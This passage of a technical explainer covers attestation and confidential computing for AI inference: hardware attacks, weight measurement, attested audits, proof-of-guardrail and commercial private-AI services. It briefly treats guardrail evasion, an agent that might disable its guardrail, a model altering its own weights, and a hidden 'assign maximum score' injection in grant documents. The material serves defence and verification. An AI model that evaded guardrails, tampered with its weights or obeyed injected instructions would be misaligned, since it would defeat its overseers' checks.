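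The makers adopted this exclusion before the attacks. Chuang and colleagues cite documents from 2020 to 2022 in which both companies declined to promise a complete defence. Server TEEs were also meant for data centres, where guards and locked rooms keep most people away from the machines. The Ritual employee, though critical of the makers, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and argues that anyone who smuggled in an interposer would probably leave traces or need accomplices who might talk.

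De Meulemeester and colleagues counter that customers buy confidential computing to protect their data even from the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. The people they say could fit an interposer include technicians, contractors, anyone who handles the machine in transit, and law enforcement with a legal order. Many blockchain networks even let any machine with a valid quote join, regardless of its location.

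So the dispute is about what "operator" means. SEV-SNP and TDX are designed to resist the operator's software and its remote administrators, and the makers treat a successful attack by those means as a flaw and try to fix it. Neither is designed to resist an operator that physically opens its own server. A customer who adopted a TEE in order to trust nobody at the hosting company gets less protection than they wanted, even if the TEE works exactly as its makers' technical papers describe.

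Some people who build the technology accept this. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google and thinks it is a mistake to try to remove the host from the circle of trust. Glaze thinks the purpose is to make it technically too expensive to hand over customer data under legal compulsion. Attacks that cost a few hundred dollars weaken this argument, but anyone who uses them still risks being found out.

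The boundary between the attacks makers defend against and those they exclude is also less clear than it sounds. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that AMD patched anyway, in December 2025, as an additional precaution. AMD also excludes some attacks that need no physical access. Its *TDXRay* places side channels, which infer secrets from patterns such as memory use, outside SEV-SNP's threat model and advises developers to write code that avoids them.

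According to the Ritual employee's post, every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so.

### Patches and revocation

Patches work against flaws that the maker accepts and can fix. Bulletins such as AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* list the lowest firmware or microcode version that includes each fix, so the engineer can set that version as the minimum. For the physical flaw it patched in December 2025, AMD instead named a flag in the platform information that a verifier can check.

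Fixes usually arrive some time after an attack is announced. AMD lists firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall dated 12 August 2026, but it planned to give server makers the platform firmware only in November for Skyfall and December for Mior. Each server maker then has to release its own update, so an AMD host may be unable to install the complete fix for some time after an attack becomes public.

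A stolen key can be revoked only after someone discovers the theft. If a thief copies an Intel key and uses it quietly, its certificate stays valid. Sakurai adds that even after a theft is known, revocation has to go through the chip maker and may take time to appear. Neither patches nor revocation removes the weakness that TEE.fail exploits, so it will last as long as the affected processors stay in service.

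### Intel's stronger memory mode

Cryptographic integrity mode helps against DDRop because each virtual machine has its own key for the check values. An attacker can no longer tamper with another customer's memory undetected, and the debug attack fails. The check values take up space otherwise used for error correction, which makes the server somewhat less reliable and may be one reason the mode is optional.

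The mode does not prevent an attacker from forging the measurement of a virtual machine they launched. The attacker can put back old data, and the processor will accept it because it had encrypted and checked that data under the right key. The mode doesn't help against TEE.fail either, since the encryption is still deterministic. A host should turn the mode on, but a customer should not rely on it to stop physical attacks.

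### Proof of where the machine is

Attestation gives no information about a server's surroundings, so a quote from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from an attacker's garage (Rezabek and colleagues, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, 2025). Since no patch can stop interposers, many defences now try to show that the machine is somewhere an attacker cannot reach.

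Large cloud companies could do this by signing a statement about their own machines, as Microsoft's Azure does, according to the Ritual employee's post. When the post appeared, Google offered no such signature for its TDX virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on one. The employee could start Google's published firmware on a private machine and get a quote that looked like one from Google's data centre. Mid-sized hosting companies such as OVH had no equivalent signature.

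*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a Platform Ownership Endorsement as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the machine's evidence. Any company can issue these statements, including one that doesn't own the machine. They last five years by default, but the draft advises issuers to choose shorter periods because a verifier has no built-in way to learn that a statement has been withdrawn. If the owner suspects that a key has been stolen, they can reset the machine to give it a new identifier, so that quotes signed with the stolen key no longer match a current statement.

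Sakurai's TEE Anchor follows the same idea but works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although Sakurai could test the Arm version only in emulation. The organisation that runs a machine reads the processor's permanent identifier and signs a certificate for it. A verifier checks the attestation as usual, then compares the identifier with the one in the certificate. On TDX this added 5.2 milliseconds, about a third of the time the ordinary check took. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

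TEE Anchor prevents an attacker from using a key stolen from a machine at home to forge a quote that passes as the hosting company's. The chip maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the home machine's processor, whose identifier the hosting company never signed, so the check fails. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and the organisation is also responsible for its suppliers. The organisation's certificate therefore records its claim to look after a machine, and the customer has to trust it to have protected that machine from physical tampering.

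Other proposals try to avoid relying on the owner's word. Data Center Execution Assurance links the TEE's evidence to a TPM that the cloud company certifies. Sakurai objects that this brings in the TPM's own weaknesses and adds a delay of 300 to 550 milliseconds. Proof of Cloud, an alliance of organisations, keeps a register of processors and their locations, which its members have confirmed. When the Ritual employee wrote, the alliance relied on human witnesses who inspected processors one by one, which is slow.

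### Lists of approved processors

The strictest defence is for the customer to accept attestations only from a list of individual processors. Chuang and colleagues recommend this for machines known to be in a secure place. The list reduces the machines worth attacking from every Intel server in the world to the few it includes. The customer has to update the list when hardware changes, and each entry is only as reliable as the visit or document that linked the processor's identifier to a machine.

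The clinic uses one server, so its list would have one processor. The engineer can read the processor's identifier from the certificate that comes with the quote. The GPU also has a certificate, and listing it would rule out a report borrowed from an unlisted GPU. The host could still move the listed GPU into another machine, so the clinic would still need the software that confirms the GPU is local.

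### The clinic's hosting company

The clinic's server has an Intel processor, so the attacks on AMD's interconnect don't apply to it, and neither does Skyfall. The serious risk comes from TEE.fail and DDRop.

If the clinic accepts a quote from any genuine Intel processor, a forger doesn't need access to the hosting company's building. Anyone who owns a server with TDX, steals its key and can redirect the clinic's connection could produce a quote that passes. The clinic can prevent this with almost no effort by accepting quotes only from the processor in its own server. A forger then has to tamper with that server, and both published methods require control of its software as well as access to the room.

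A remote administrator at the hosting company has administrative control of the server but perhaps not physical access to it, and an outside intruder starts with neither. Against those two, a valid quote from the listed processor remains strong evidence. The company as a whole has both, and if it is willing to open its own server, the hardware costs very little. If the interposer stayed in place for a month while the clinic sent 30,000 letters, the parts would cost about half a cent per letter. The deterrent is therefore what the company would lose if an employee revealed the forgery.

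The clinic can make collusion harder if the hosting company rents space in a data centre that someone else owns. The data centre's owner controls the doors and could issue the endorsement for the server, since Intel's draft allows an issuer other than the machine's owner. The hosting company's staff could still visit their own rack, but the data centre's owner would have a record of each visit.

Fitting an interposer normally requires switching the server off to remove a memory module. The clinic's routine already includes a full check after every restart, but the server would still pass that check with an interposer fitted. So the clinic should also ask why the server went down and compare the answer with the record of visits. If somebody fitted the interposer before delivery, there would be no shutdown or visit to trace, and only a physical inspection could find it. The clinic should also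 ask for cryptographic integrity mode, because it closes the debug route.

If the clinic cannot accept that the hosting company's owners might read the letters, none of these measures is enough, and the clinic should run the model on a machine in its own building. Otherwise it can reasonably use the hosting company.

The independent timestamp on each day's clinic records should cover the quote and its certificates as well as the letters and replies. Otherwise, if someone stole the server's Intel key next year and signed a quote that appeared to date from this year, a regulator might be unable to tell it from a real one.

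## Showing which model, safeguard or test ran

Even if the clinic's attestation quote is genuine and comes from the listed processor, the registers the engineer checked on Monday don't cover the model's weights, which total about 32 gigabytes. The host could therefore start the approved software and then have it load a cheaper model.

### How weights enter the evidence

In the simplest method, the serving program hashes the weights as it loads them, then extends a runtime register with the hash or puts it in the quote's caller-supplied field. The program has to hash the same copy it will use. If it hashes the file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, the host can swap the file in between.

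Hashing time is proportional to the size of the model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) report in *PAL\*M* that hashing the 15 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B took about 27 seconds on a server with TDX and an H100. At that speed, hashing the clinic's model would take about a minute each time the server starts.

The other method puts the weights on a read-only disk and measures one hash that covers the whole disk. Linux does this with dm-verity, which some hosts also use for the system disk. It divides the disk into small blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in groups until a single root hash remains.

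Suppose a tiny model fills four blocks, whose hashes are 120, 305, 871 and 046. The toy rule from earlier combines two hashes by multiplying the first by 37, adding the second and keeping the last three digits. The first pair gives 120 × 37 + 305 = 4,745, which leaves 745. The second gives 871 × 37 + 46 = 32,273, which leaves 273. Combining these gives 745 × 37 + 273 = 27,838, so the root hash is 838. When the program reads the third block, the kernel hashes it, fetches only the hashes 046 and 745, and repeats the last two steps. If the host has altered the block and its hash is now 872, the result is 875 instead of 838 and the read fails.

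COCOON, a network that runs AI models on its members' GPUs, uses this method because models are too large for TDX to measure directly. According to COCOON's *GPU Confidential Computing*, a script downloads a specified version of a model, packs it into an archive and calculates the root hash. Each server then advertises the model's name with that hash. Several protected machines on one server can share the same disk, since none can write to it.

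If the host can pass in the root hash as an ordinary setting after start-up, it can supply a different disk with its own valid root hash. The clinic's adviser should therefore check in the source code that the root hash, or the hash of the loaded weights, reaches a register or a signed field before the program answers its first request.

### Where the expected values come from

For software, the best source is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Ordinary builds often differ from one run to the next because the tools add timestamps or handle files in varying order, so COCOON's script sorts the files and fixes their timestamps. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that without a reproducible build, a customer can see that a server runs some fixed software but not which software. With one, a single person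 can expose a substitution by rebuilding the image and publishing the mismatch.

Some builds cannot be reproduced even when the source is public. Trask and colleagues used Google's Confidential Space, whose operating system takes private signing keys as inputs to the build, so outsiders cannot build an identical file. In *Attestable Builds*, Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) instead compile the program inside a TEE, which attests that a particular file came from a particular snapshot of the source. The customer then has to trust the chip that compiled the program as well as the one that runs it.

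Weights have no source code for the clinic to recompile, and training the model again would be far too expensive, so the reference value has to come from the publisher, who can sign a list of the files' hashes. Anyone can check the signature with the publisher's public key, even if the files came from another download site. The publisher should keep the signing key in an HSM, and limit and record who may request a signature.

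The clinic's host runs an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B. If the host made that version itself from the publisher's 16-bit files, its hash won't match anything the publisher signed. The adviser could repeat the conversion to check it, if the tool gives identical output each time. Otherwise, the host can convert the model inside a TEE and attest the hashes of both versions. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, and measurement and attestation increased the conversion time from 774 to 813 seconds.

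Signatures don't stop a publisher or host from approving a second, doctored version for one customer. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of approved versions, makes this hard to hide. The log's operator combines all the entries into one root hash with a tree like the one on the disk. Anyone who has kept an older root can check that the newer list still contains every older entry. If the clinic accepts only versions that appear in the log, the host must publish a doctored version before using it. Somebody still has to read the entries, because harmful versions can be logged too. Several AI companies publish their server software this way, as the next section describes.

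In Bicakci's grant-review design, a funding agency signs a list of the approved hashes of the model, scoring rubric, prompt template and runtime when it adopts its evaluation policy, and enters the list in a log. The agency then cannot quietly change the list after an applicant complains. Bicakci points out that an agency that maintains its own list has a conflict of interest, and would prefer an independent body to hold it. For the same reason, the clinic's adviser should keep the clinic's reference values.

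### When the host updates something

What the clinic has to do after an update depends on what the host has changed.

| What the host changes | What the evidence shows | What the clinic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or serving program | A different software measurement | Examine and rebuild the new version |
| Weights, or the number of bits per parameter | A different model hash | Get a new reference value and test the model again |
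| Instructions or settings in a measured file | A different hash for that file | Read the change and test again |
| Instructions or settings supplied after start-up | Nothing | Ask the host to move them into a measured file |

Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very capable model tried to alter its own weights or surroundings, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. Ordinary attestation would not do this, because the hardware measures software only when it loads. dm-verity keeps checking after that, but it checks only the blocks that the kernel reads from disk, and a running model's weights are in GPU memory. Halting the machine would require a separate program that repeatedly measures the weights there.

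### Tying a test score to a model

A test result can identify the model it applies to by the model's hash. Running a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) normally requires one side to trust the other, because either the developer gives its weights to the auditor or the auditor sends the questions to the developer, who might later train on them.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run the test inside a TEE so that neither side sees the other's files. Their protocol has three steps:

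1. If the full model is too large for the TEE, a TEE first makes a smaller, quantized version and attests the hashes of both.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor the encrypted test program and questions, to a fresh TEE. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile test code cannot interfere, and releases one overall score. An attestation ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and goes into a transparency log.
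3. When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the audited one. It returns the reply with an attestation that covers the model, prompt, reply and score.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. The team sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with ordinary machines.

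| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general-knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the four-core machine without an enclave. Most of the cost comes from running without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. At 1.84 tokens per second, one of the clinic's 500-token replies would take four and a half minutes.

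Attesting the conversion proves that the small model was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. This weakens Schnabl and colleagues' suggestion that a developer could deploy the full model and use the attested conversion to argue that the small version's test is a valid approximation. The two models' accuracy differed by 7.5 points, partly because the two set-ups also allowed different prompt lengths. The toxicity results were closer, with harmful output in 2.4% of cases for the 4-bit model in the enclave and 2.6% for the 16-bit one.

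Users of the prototype also have to trust Amazon, which made the hardware. Running the same audit on several makers' chips would let each reader choose which maker to trust, but then a security breach of any one of the chips could leak the model's weights and the audit questions.

In August 2026 Google announced a test of the same idea on a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the aim as keeping the questions from reaching the model before the evaluation. Trask and colleagues report that AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an Intel server with one confidential H100. The questions came from a reserve set by the industry group MLCommons that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content.

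In this pilot's design, both sides approve the code before it runs. Either side may hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. The side that rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special power.

The pilot met this design only partly. Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also owned the data centre, and its services signed and verified the attestation. A host could carry out the interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026 alone, so Trask and colleagues are too optimistic in arguing that the host and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat such a system. AVERI had better protection than if it had sent its questions through Google's ordinary service, but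 much of that protection still depended on Google's good conduct.

Each of these systems builds its own chain of trust from the chip up. The 2026 conference paper *Cove* criticises this approach because developers have to rebuild the chain for each new combination of parties.

### Attested model cards

Buyers may want to know more about a model than its test score. Many developers publish a model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, training and test results. A datasheet similarly describes a set of training data. Readers normally have to trust that these documents are accurate.

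*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) generates the entries inside a TEE instead. A small program calculates one property, such as a model's accuracy or the proportion of women in a dataset, and the TEE attests the result along with hashes of the files used. A trusted certifier approves each program's hash for particular kinds of claim, so a program approved only for accuracy cannot be used to support a claim about fairness. Certifiers can also vouch for things no program can calculate, such as where a dataset came from.

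Duddu and colleagues add a third document, the inference card, which ties one output to its input and model. Their SGX prototype used models with at most 15 million parameters. Attesting an accuracy test added less than 0.35% to its running time, but attesting one reply from the smallest model added about 30 milliseconds to a task that took less than one millisecond. When the program attested a signing key once and used it to sign each reply, each signature took 0.18 milliseconds. The clinic's host signs its replies in the same way.

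PAL\*M extends these cards to large language models on confidential GPUs. Answering a single prompt with Llama-3.1-8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, mostly because of the time needed to hash the weights. A 50-prompt conversation took 256 seconds instead of 227, because one hash of the weights covered the whole conversation.

Training data pose a harder problem. A training program often reads records in random order from a disk that the host controls, and an ordinary running hash would change with the order. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as the program reads it and multiply the hashes together:

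fingerprint = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … (mod a large prime)

Multiplying the toy hashes 12, 25 and 40 modulo the prime 101 gives 82 in any order. Each hash also covers the record's position in the dataset, so the host cannot substitute one record for another. Hashing took about 2.4 milliseconds per record and lengthened the training of GPT-2, a small language model, from 401 to 425 minutes.

Anyone can link cards whose hashes match. One card can show that a model was trained on certain data, a second that it reached a certain score, and a third that it wrote a certain reply. The clinic probably can't obtain the first card, because unless Qwen's developers trained the model under attestation, nobody can produce that evidence without training it again. Duddu and colleagues also warn that if a training program contains a faulty privacy method, the card will still accurately record that the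 program used it.

### Proving that a safety filter ran

Some buyers care more about a model's safeguards than about the model itself. A guardrail is a program that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those that break a rule. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the developer of an AI agent to prove that a named open-source guardrail ran, without showing users the agent's private instructions.

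A public wrapper program contains the guardrail and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper before the developer loads the private agent into it. For each message, the wrapper returns the reply with an attestation of its measurement and a hash of the message and reply. The user compares the measurement with the one expected for the public code.

The team tested this on Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times and altered the attestation and the reply 100 times each. The checks caught every change, which is expected if the hashes and signatures work. Guardrails and replies took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary machine, though times varied considerably between messages. Each attestation took another tenth of a second. The protected machine cost 18.5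 times as much as the smallest ordinary machine that would be sufficient, but still only $0.192 an hour.

The guardrail was far less reliable than the proof that it ran. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, on a public set of conversations. It caught 54% of the unsafe ones, and 41% of those it labelled unsafe were harmless. A user could therefore have a valid proof that the guardrail ran and still receive a harmful reply. A developer can also deliberately get harmful replies past the guardrail, because its code is public and anyone can practise evading it. Jin and colleagues state that their system does not prove safety, and they recommend that users ask for guardrails that the research community has tested well.

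In the same experiment, Llama Guard and GPT-5.1, the model behind the agent, ran on outside services that the enclave contacted over the internet. The attested code fixed which services it called, but users had to trust those services to run the right models. If the service running Llama Guard had swapped it for a weaker model, the proof would have looked the same.

The private agent is another weak point because the TEE does not measure it. If the agent could run commands inside the enclave, it might switch the guardrail off, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only text instructions, not executable code.

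### Records of individual decisions

Bicakci's design goes further and links every part of a decision so that an appeals board can check it later. For each grant application, the TEE signs a bundle containing hashes of the original submission, the cleaned-up text and the full model input, along with the model's scores and reasons, the attestation and an independent timestamp. A human panel makes the final decision, which the agency records separately. The design has no prototype, so its cost and speed are unknown.

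Applicants write the documents that the model reads, so one could hide an instruction such as "assign maximum score" in white text or in a file's properties. In the cleaning step, a program removes hidden content, looks for phrases that resemble commands, and adds a report of what it found to the bundle.

This program runs outside the TEE. If it dropped a paragraph that helped the applicant's case, the TEE would still attest to a score for the shortened text. Bicakci's remedy is to keep the hashes of both versions and require the cleaning to give the same result every time, so an auditor with the original file can repeat it. The auditor needs the cleaning program as well as the bundle, and has to make this check separately because the quote would pass verification without it. Running the program inside the TEE would remove the need to repeat it, but would add complicated document-reading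 code to the software that examiners have to trust.

### From the same bytes to the same behaviour

All these systems rely on matching hashes. If the model that answered has the same hash as a model that somebody tested, the two are the same file, so the test results apply to the model that answered. But those results hold only for the conditions of the test. Schnabl and colleagues compared three processor set-ups running the same 4-bit model, which scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%. They attribute the differences to the random choices a model makes when it writes. Longer prompts, a different hidden instruction or a tool that returns false information could change the results much more.

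Some of these conditions are easy to leave out of a measurement. For example, a host may give the model hidden instructions after start-up or let it consult a database on another machine. The quote then covers the program that reads this material but not the material. A signed record for each reply partly fixes this if the program hashes the complete text the model received, including anything the host or a tool added.

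A provider can also report results selectively. Trask and colleagues cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, in which one developer privately tested 27 versions and published only the best result. The score for each version could have had a valid attestation. The log would have to record every test before it began so that readers could see how many results the developer had withheld.

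Attestation also protects only the people who check it. A host could keep one server running the promised model for customers who ask for evidence, send everybody else to a cheaper model, and still truthfully advertise its attested service. In the third step of Attestable Audits, every reply comes with evidence of the audited model, but this doesn't help a user whose software ignores it. The clinic's software should reject any reply without a valid signature from that morning's key, because the host could switch models between occasional manual checks.

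### What the clinic has to test

The clinic should ask its host to put everything that shapes a reply on one measured disk: the 8-bit weights, the serving program's settings, the standard wording that surrounds each letter, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The clinic sends its own instructions with each letter, so the signed record of the prompt already covers them. If the host adds a safety filter, the filter's model should be on the same disk, not on an outside service.

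The adviser then needs evidence about how this combination behaves. A published score for Qwen2.5-32B probably applies to the 16-bit weights, and general-knowledge questions are a poor test of how it answers patient letters. The clinic could invent 300 letters, have a doctor mark the replies, and store the marks with the hashes of everything on the disk. If none of the 300 replies contains a serious error, the clinic can be about 95% confident that the serious error rate for similar letters is below 1%. At 1,000 letters a day, that could still mean up to ten serious errors daily, so staff should keep reading the replies before acting on them.

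Some of the invented letters should contain hidden or misleading instructions, because real patients and people writing for them can put anything into a letter. The clinic should repeat the whole set whenever a hash on the disk changes. It could skip this for a kernel update that leaves the disk untouched. However, a new GPU driver can change how arithmetic is rounded, so the clinic should run at least a smaller test after installing one.

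## Assessing AI services that publish attestations

A phone user who wants a summary of a private message doesn't have the clinic's engineer, adviser and server, so Apple, Meta and Google build the checks into their own software. The phone or app examines the server's evidence and encrypts the message only for a server that passes. The clinic can learn from these designs and from the faults that outside reviewers found in them. It should also remember that the company that runs the servers writes the program that checks them.

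### One request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for tasks too demanding for the AI model on a phone or Mac. Suppose a doctor at the clinic asks an iPhone to summarise an email from a patient. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that summaries went to Apple's servers, while proofreading and rewriting stayed on the device. Apple's software chose where to run each task without telling the user, and it had no setting for using only the local model.

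Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the phone and servers then handle the email:

1. The phone attaches a single-use token that it obtained earlier. Apple signs these tokens blind, which means without seeing their numbers, so a token shows that a request is legitimate but not whose it is.
2. The phone sends the request through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. Apple's load balancer, which distributes the work, sees which model the request needs but not the address, and returns a short list of servers.
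3. The phone checks each server on the list. Apple must have certified the keys in the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, and the measurements must match a software release in Apple's public transparency log.
4. The phone encrypts the request for the servers that pass.
5. One of them decrypts the email, returns the summary and deletes the data.

The log contains the measurements of all code that runs on the servers, and Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. Apple also publishes the software itself, but may do so up to 90 days after the log entry. A new release could therefore handle patients' emails for almost three months before any outsider could inspect the software, although Apple could not later deny having approved it.

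Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a toolkit that lets researchers check the log's consistency, start a published release in a virtual machine on a Mac, test it with demonstration models, and modify and debug it. Apple publishes source code only for some security-critical parts, and Dittmar and colleagues note that nobody can reproduce the builds. Researchers therefore have to analyse much of the system as machine code, which is slow.

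Dittmar and colleagues also examined the device side. They confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the published protocol, but found that the servers did not enforce all of it. The researchers could use a "one-time" token two to five times, and the servers accepted a longer-lived credential with its signature blanked out. These faults mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service. Another fault affects privacy, because each token contains a value that could let the server processing a request work out which other requests came from the same device.

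Attestation cannot show where a server is or who has opened it, so Apple relies on supply-chain checks. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the machine, then checks the components again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over this provisioning for Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025), which covers the year to July 2025.

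PCC has also grown since its launch. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a revision of Apple's security guide that adds image generation, analysis of home security video and agents that use tools. One new component keeps "bounded cross-request state" during a conversation, so researchers checking that the servers retain nothing have more to examine than in 2024.

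### Apple's software on Google's servers

In June 2026 Apple began running some PCC workloads in Google's data centres, on servers with Intel TDX processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still decides which software its devices trust, and that the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

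To protect this arrangement, Apple keeps its own append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. It also requires evidence from at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. InfoQ (2026) concludes that an attacker who compromised only one of Intel, NVIDIA or Google could not break the chain of trust.

That is a good defence against TEE.fail, in which one stolen Intel key was enough to forge all the evidence. It doesn't stop someone in the data centre from reading memory traffic on a genuine server, because that attack requires no forgery. Apple's main protection against this is to choose servers without knowing who sent the request, so an attacker with one tampered machine cannot direct a particular person's emails to it.

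### A logged program can still keep data

Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small imitation of such a service to test whether an approved program could secretly learn from what it processes. Two programs converted the same 27 photographs and returned identical image files. The test client accepted both programs because each had a valid attestation and an entry in the log. But one program also kept a gradient of about 48 kilobytes, a set of numbers used to adjust a model in training. The researchers could use it to reconstruct, almost perfectly, the 64-by-64-pixel image the program had learned from.

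Husain and Nguyen used photographs because Apple's new Reference Image feature sends raw camera data to Private Cloud Compute (PCC). They do not suggest that Apple trains on such photographs, and they wrote and approved both programs themselves. Under Apple's publication policy, outsiders would eventually receive the learning program and could find the extra code. But the experiment shows that comparing outputs would never reveal it. Someone has to read the program and check what it may store or send, which is why Apple's ban on general-purpose logging matters as much as the log of releases. Husain and Nguyen recommend an explicit policy against learning and independent checks of each program's permissions.

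### Meta's Private Processing

Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests wording, and Meta says its staff cannot access the messages. The system runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains what the app checks. The app contains AMD's root key, the minimum firmware versions it will accept and the public key of the company that keeps the software log. It sends the server a nonce and rejects the server unless all the required software has a valid log entry and none of it is on a revocation list. Signatures on the revocation list expire after 24 hours, which limits how long a server can keep presenting an old list.

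Cloudflare keeps the log, which is an advantage over a log that Meta keeps itself. But the log is a signed list, not the tree of hashes described in the previous section, so outsiders have no compact proof that the newest list still contains every older entry.

Meta gives the logged programs to "eligible researchers". It also logs hashes of the model's weights and the system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) but keeps their contents private, so an outsider can tell that Meta changed the model but not how. The log also lists the AMD chips Meta has authorised, for the same purpose as the clinic's list of one processor.

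Some data leave the protected machine by design. When the model searches the web for current information, it writes a query and sends it in plain text through Meta's ordinary servers to a search engine. Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each prompt to five searches, so up to 500 characters based on a private conversation can leave with each prompt. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the searches. Users can read the searches afterwards and switch web search off.

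The security company Trail of Bits reviewed the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. zabuqasem, in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, summarises four of the serious ones:

| Fault | What an attacker could have done |
|---|---|
| The virtual machine loaded some settings after the measurement | Add a setting that made programs load extra code, with no change to the measurement |
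| The measurement left out the tables that describe the hardware | Have the host describe a fake device that could read the machine's memory |
| The check took the firmware's word for its own patch level | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as patched |
| The client sent no nonce | Steal a connection key once and keep reusing it with the old attestation |

These are mostly mistakes in how Meta used the hardware, and any host, including the clinic's, could make them. Medium-severity findings concerned anonymity. If Meta could give one user a different encryption key from everyone else, it could recognise that user's requests, so Meta now has another company distribute the keys.

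CyberInsider (2026) reports that Meta addressed all the issues before releasing the feature. NCC Group, another security company, found 21 more issues in a separate review, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Neither review proved the feature secure, because researchers later found the relay weakness that affects Meta's attested connections.

Meta's white paper is also too confident when it treats attacks that defeat attestation as out of scope on the grounds that they would need the hardware vendors' collusion. Mior and Fabricked needed only control of the host, which Meta's own administrators have. The paper does acknowledge elsewhere that researchers have bypassed TEEs from the host, and it lists monitoring and anonymous routing as defences. Meta can also raise the minimum firmware version in the app, but only after the fixes have reached its servers.

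### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on its phones. According to TechInformed, early uses include Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on the Pixel 10, and summaries in the Recorder app. The models run on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. In a technical brief, Google calls the TPU platform "comparable to a typical TEE" and says that administrators cannot access the workloads. Servers attest to one another before they exchange user data, and other companies run the relays that hide users' IP addresses.

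Google makes the TPU, writes the software and runs the data centre, so the user has no independent root of trust for the chip that does most of the computation. This makes an outside review especially valuable. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the overall architecture, the encrypted connections and the TPU platform, but not the phone apps or the part of the system that runs on AMD's SEV-SNP. The review is therefore evidence about Google's own design and code, but not about the AMD isolation that several attacks have since broken.

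NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through the relay could sometimes reveal who had sent a request. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google rated the risk low because traffic from many simultaneous users makes the timing hard to interpret.

### Anthropic and Pattern Labs' proposal

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design paper and does not describe a service that customers can use. When the paper came out, Anthropic said it was "researching and building" the technology. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, presents the paper as a step towards future systems. A later forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gave a roughly 70% chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI would launch such services by mid-2027.

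In the proposed approach, data stay encrypted until they reach a server that has proved it is trustworthy. Anthropic wants this to protect its model weights from theft and to protect its users' data. The two goals need different checks. To protect the weights, Anthropic's own key server only needs to check each machine before releasing the decryption key. Customers gain assurance only if they can also check the machine with their own software and find out what the approved program does with prompts. If Anthropic launches a service, buyers should ask whether it lets them do this.

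### Machines that belong to strangers

COCOON, the network whose measured model disks appeared in the previous section, pays people to run AI models on their own GPUs. Telegram founder Pavel Durov announced that it was live in November 2025. COCOON identifies models better than the large companies do, because its models are open and anyone can check the root hash.

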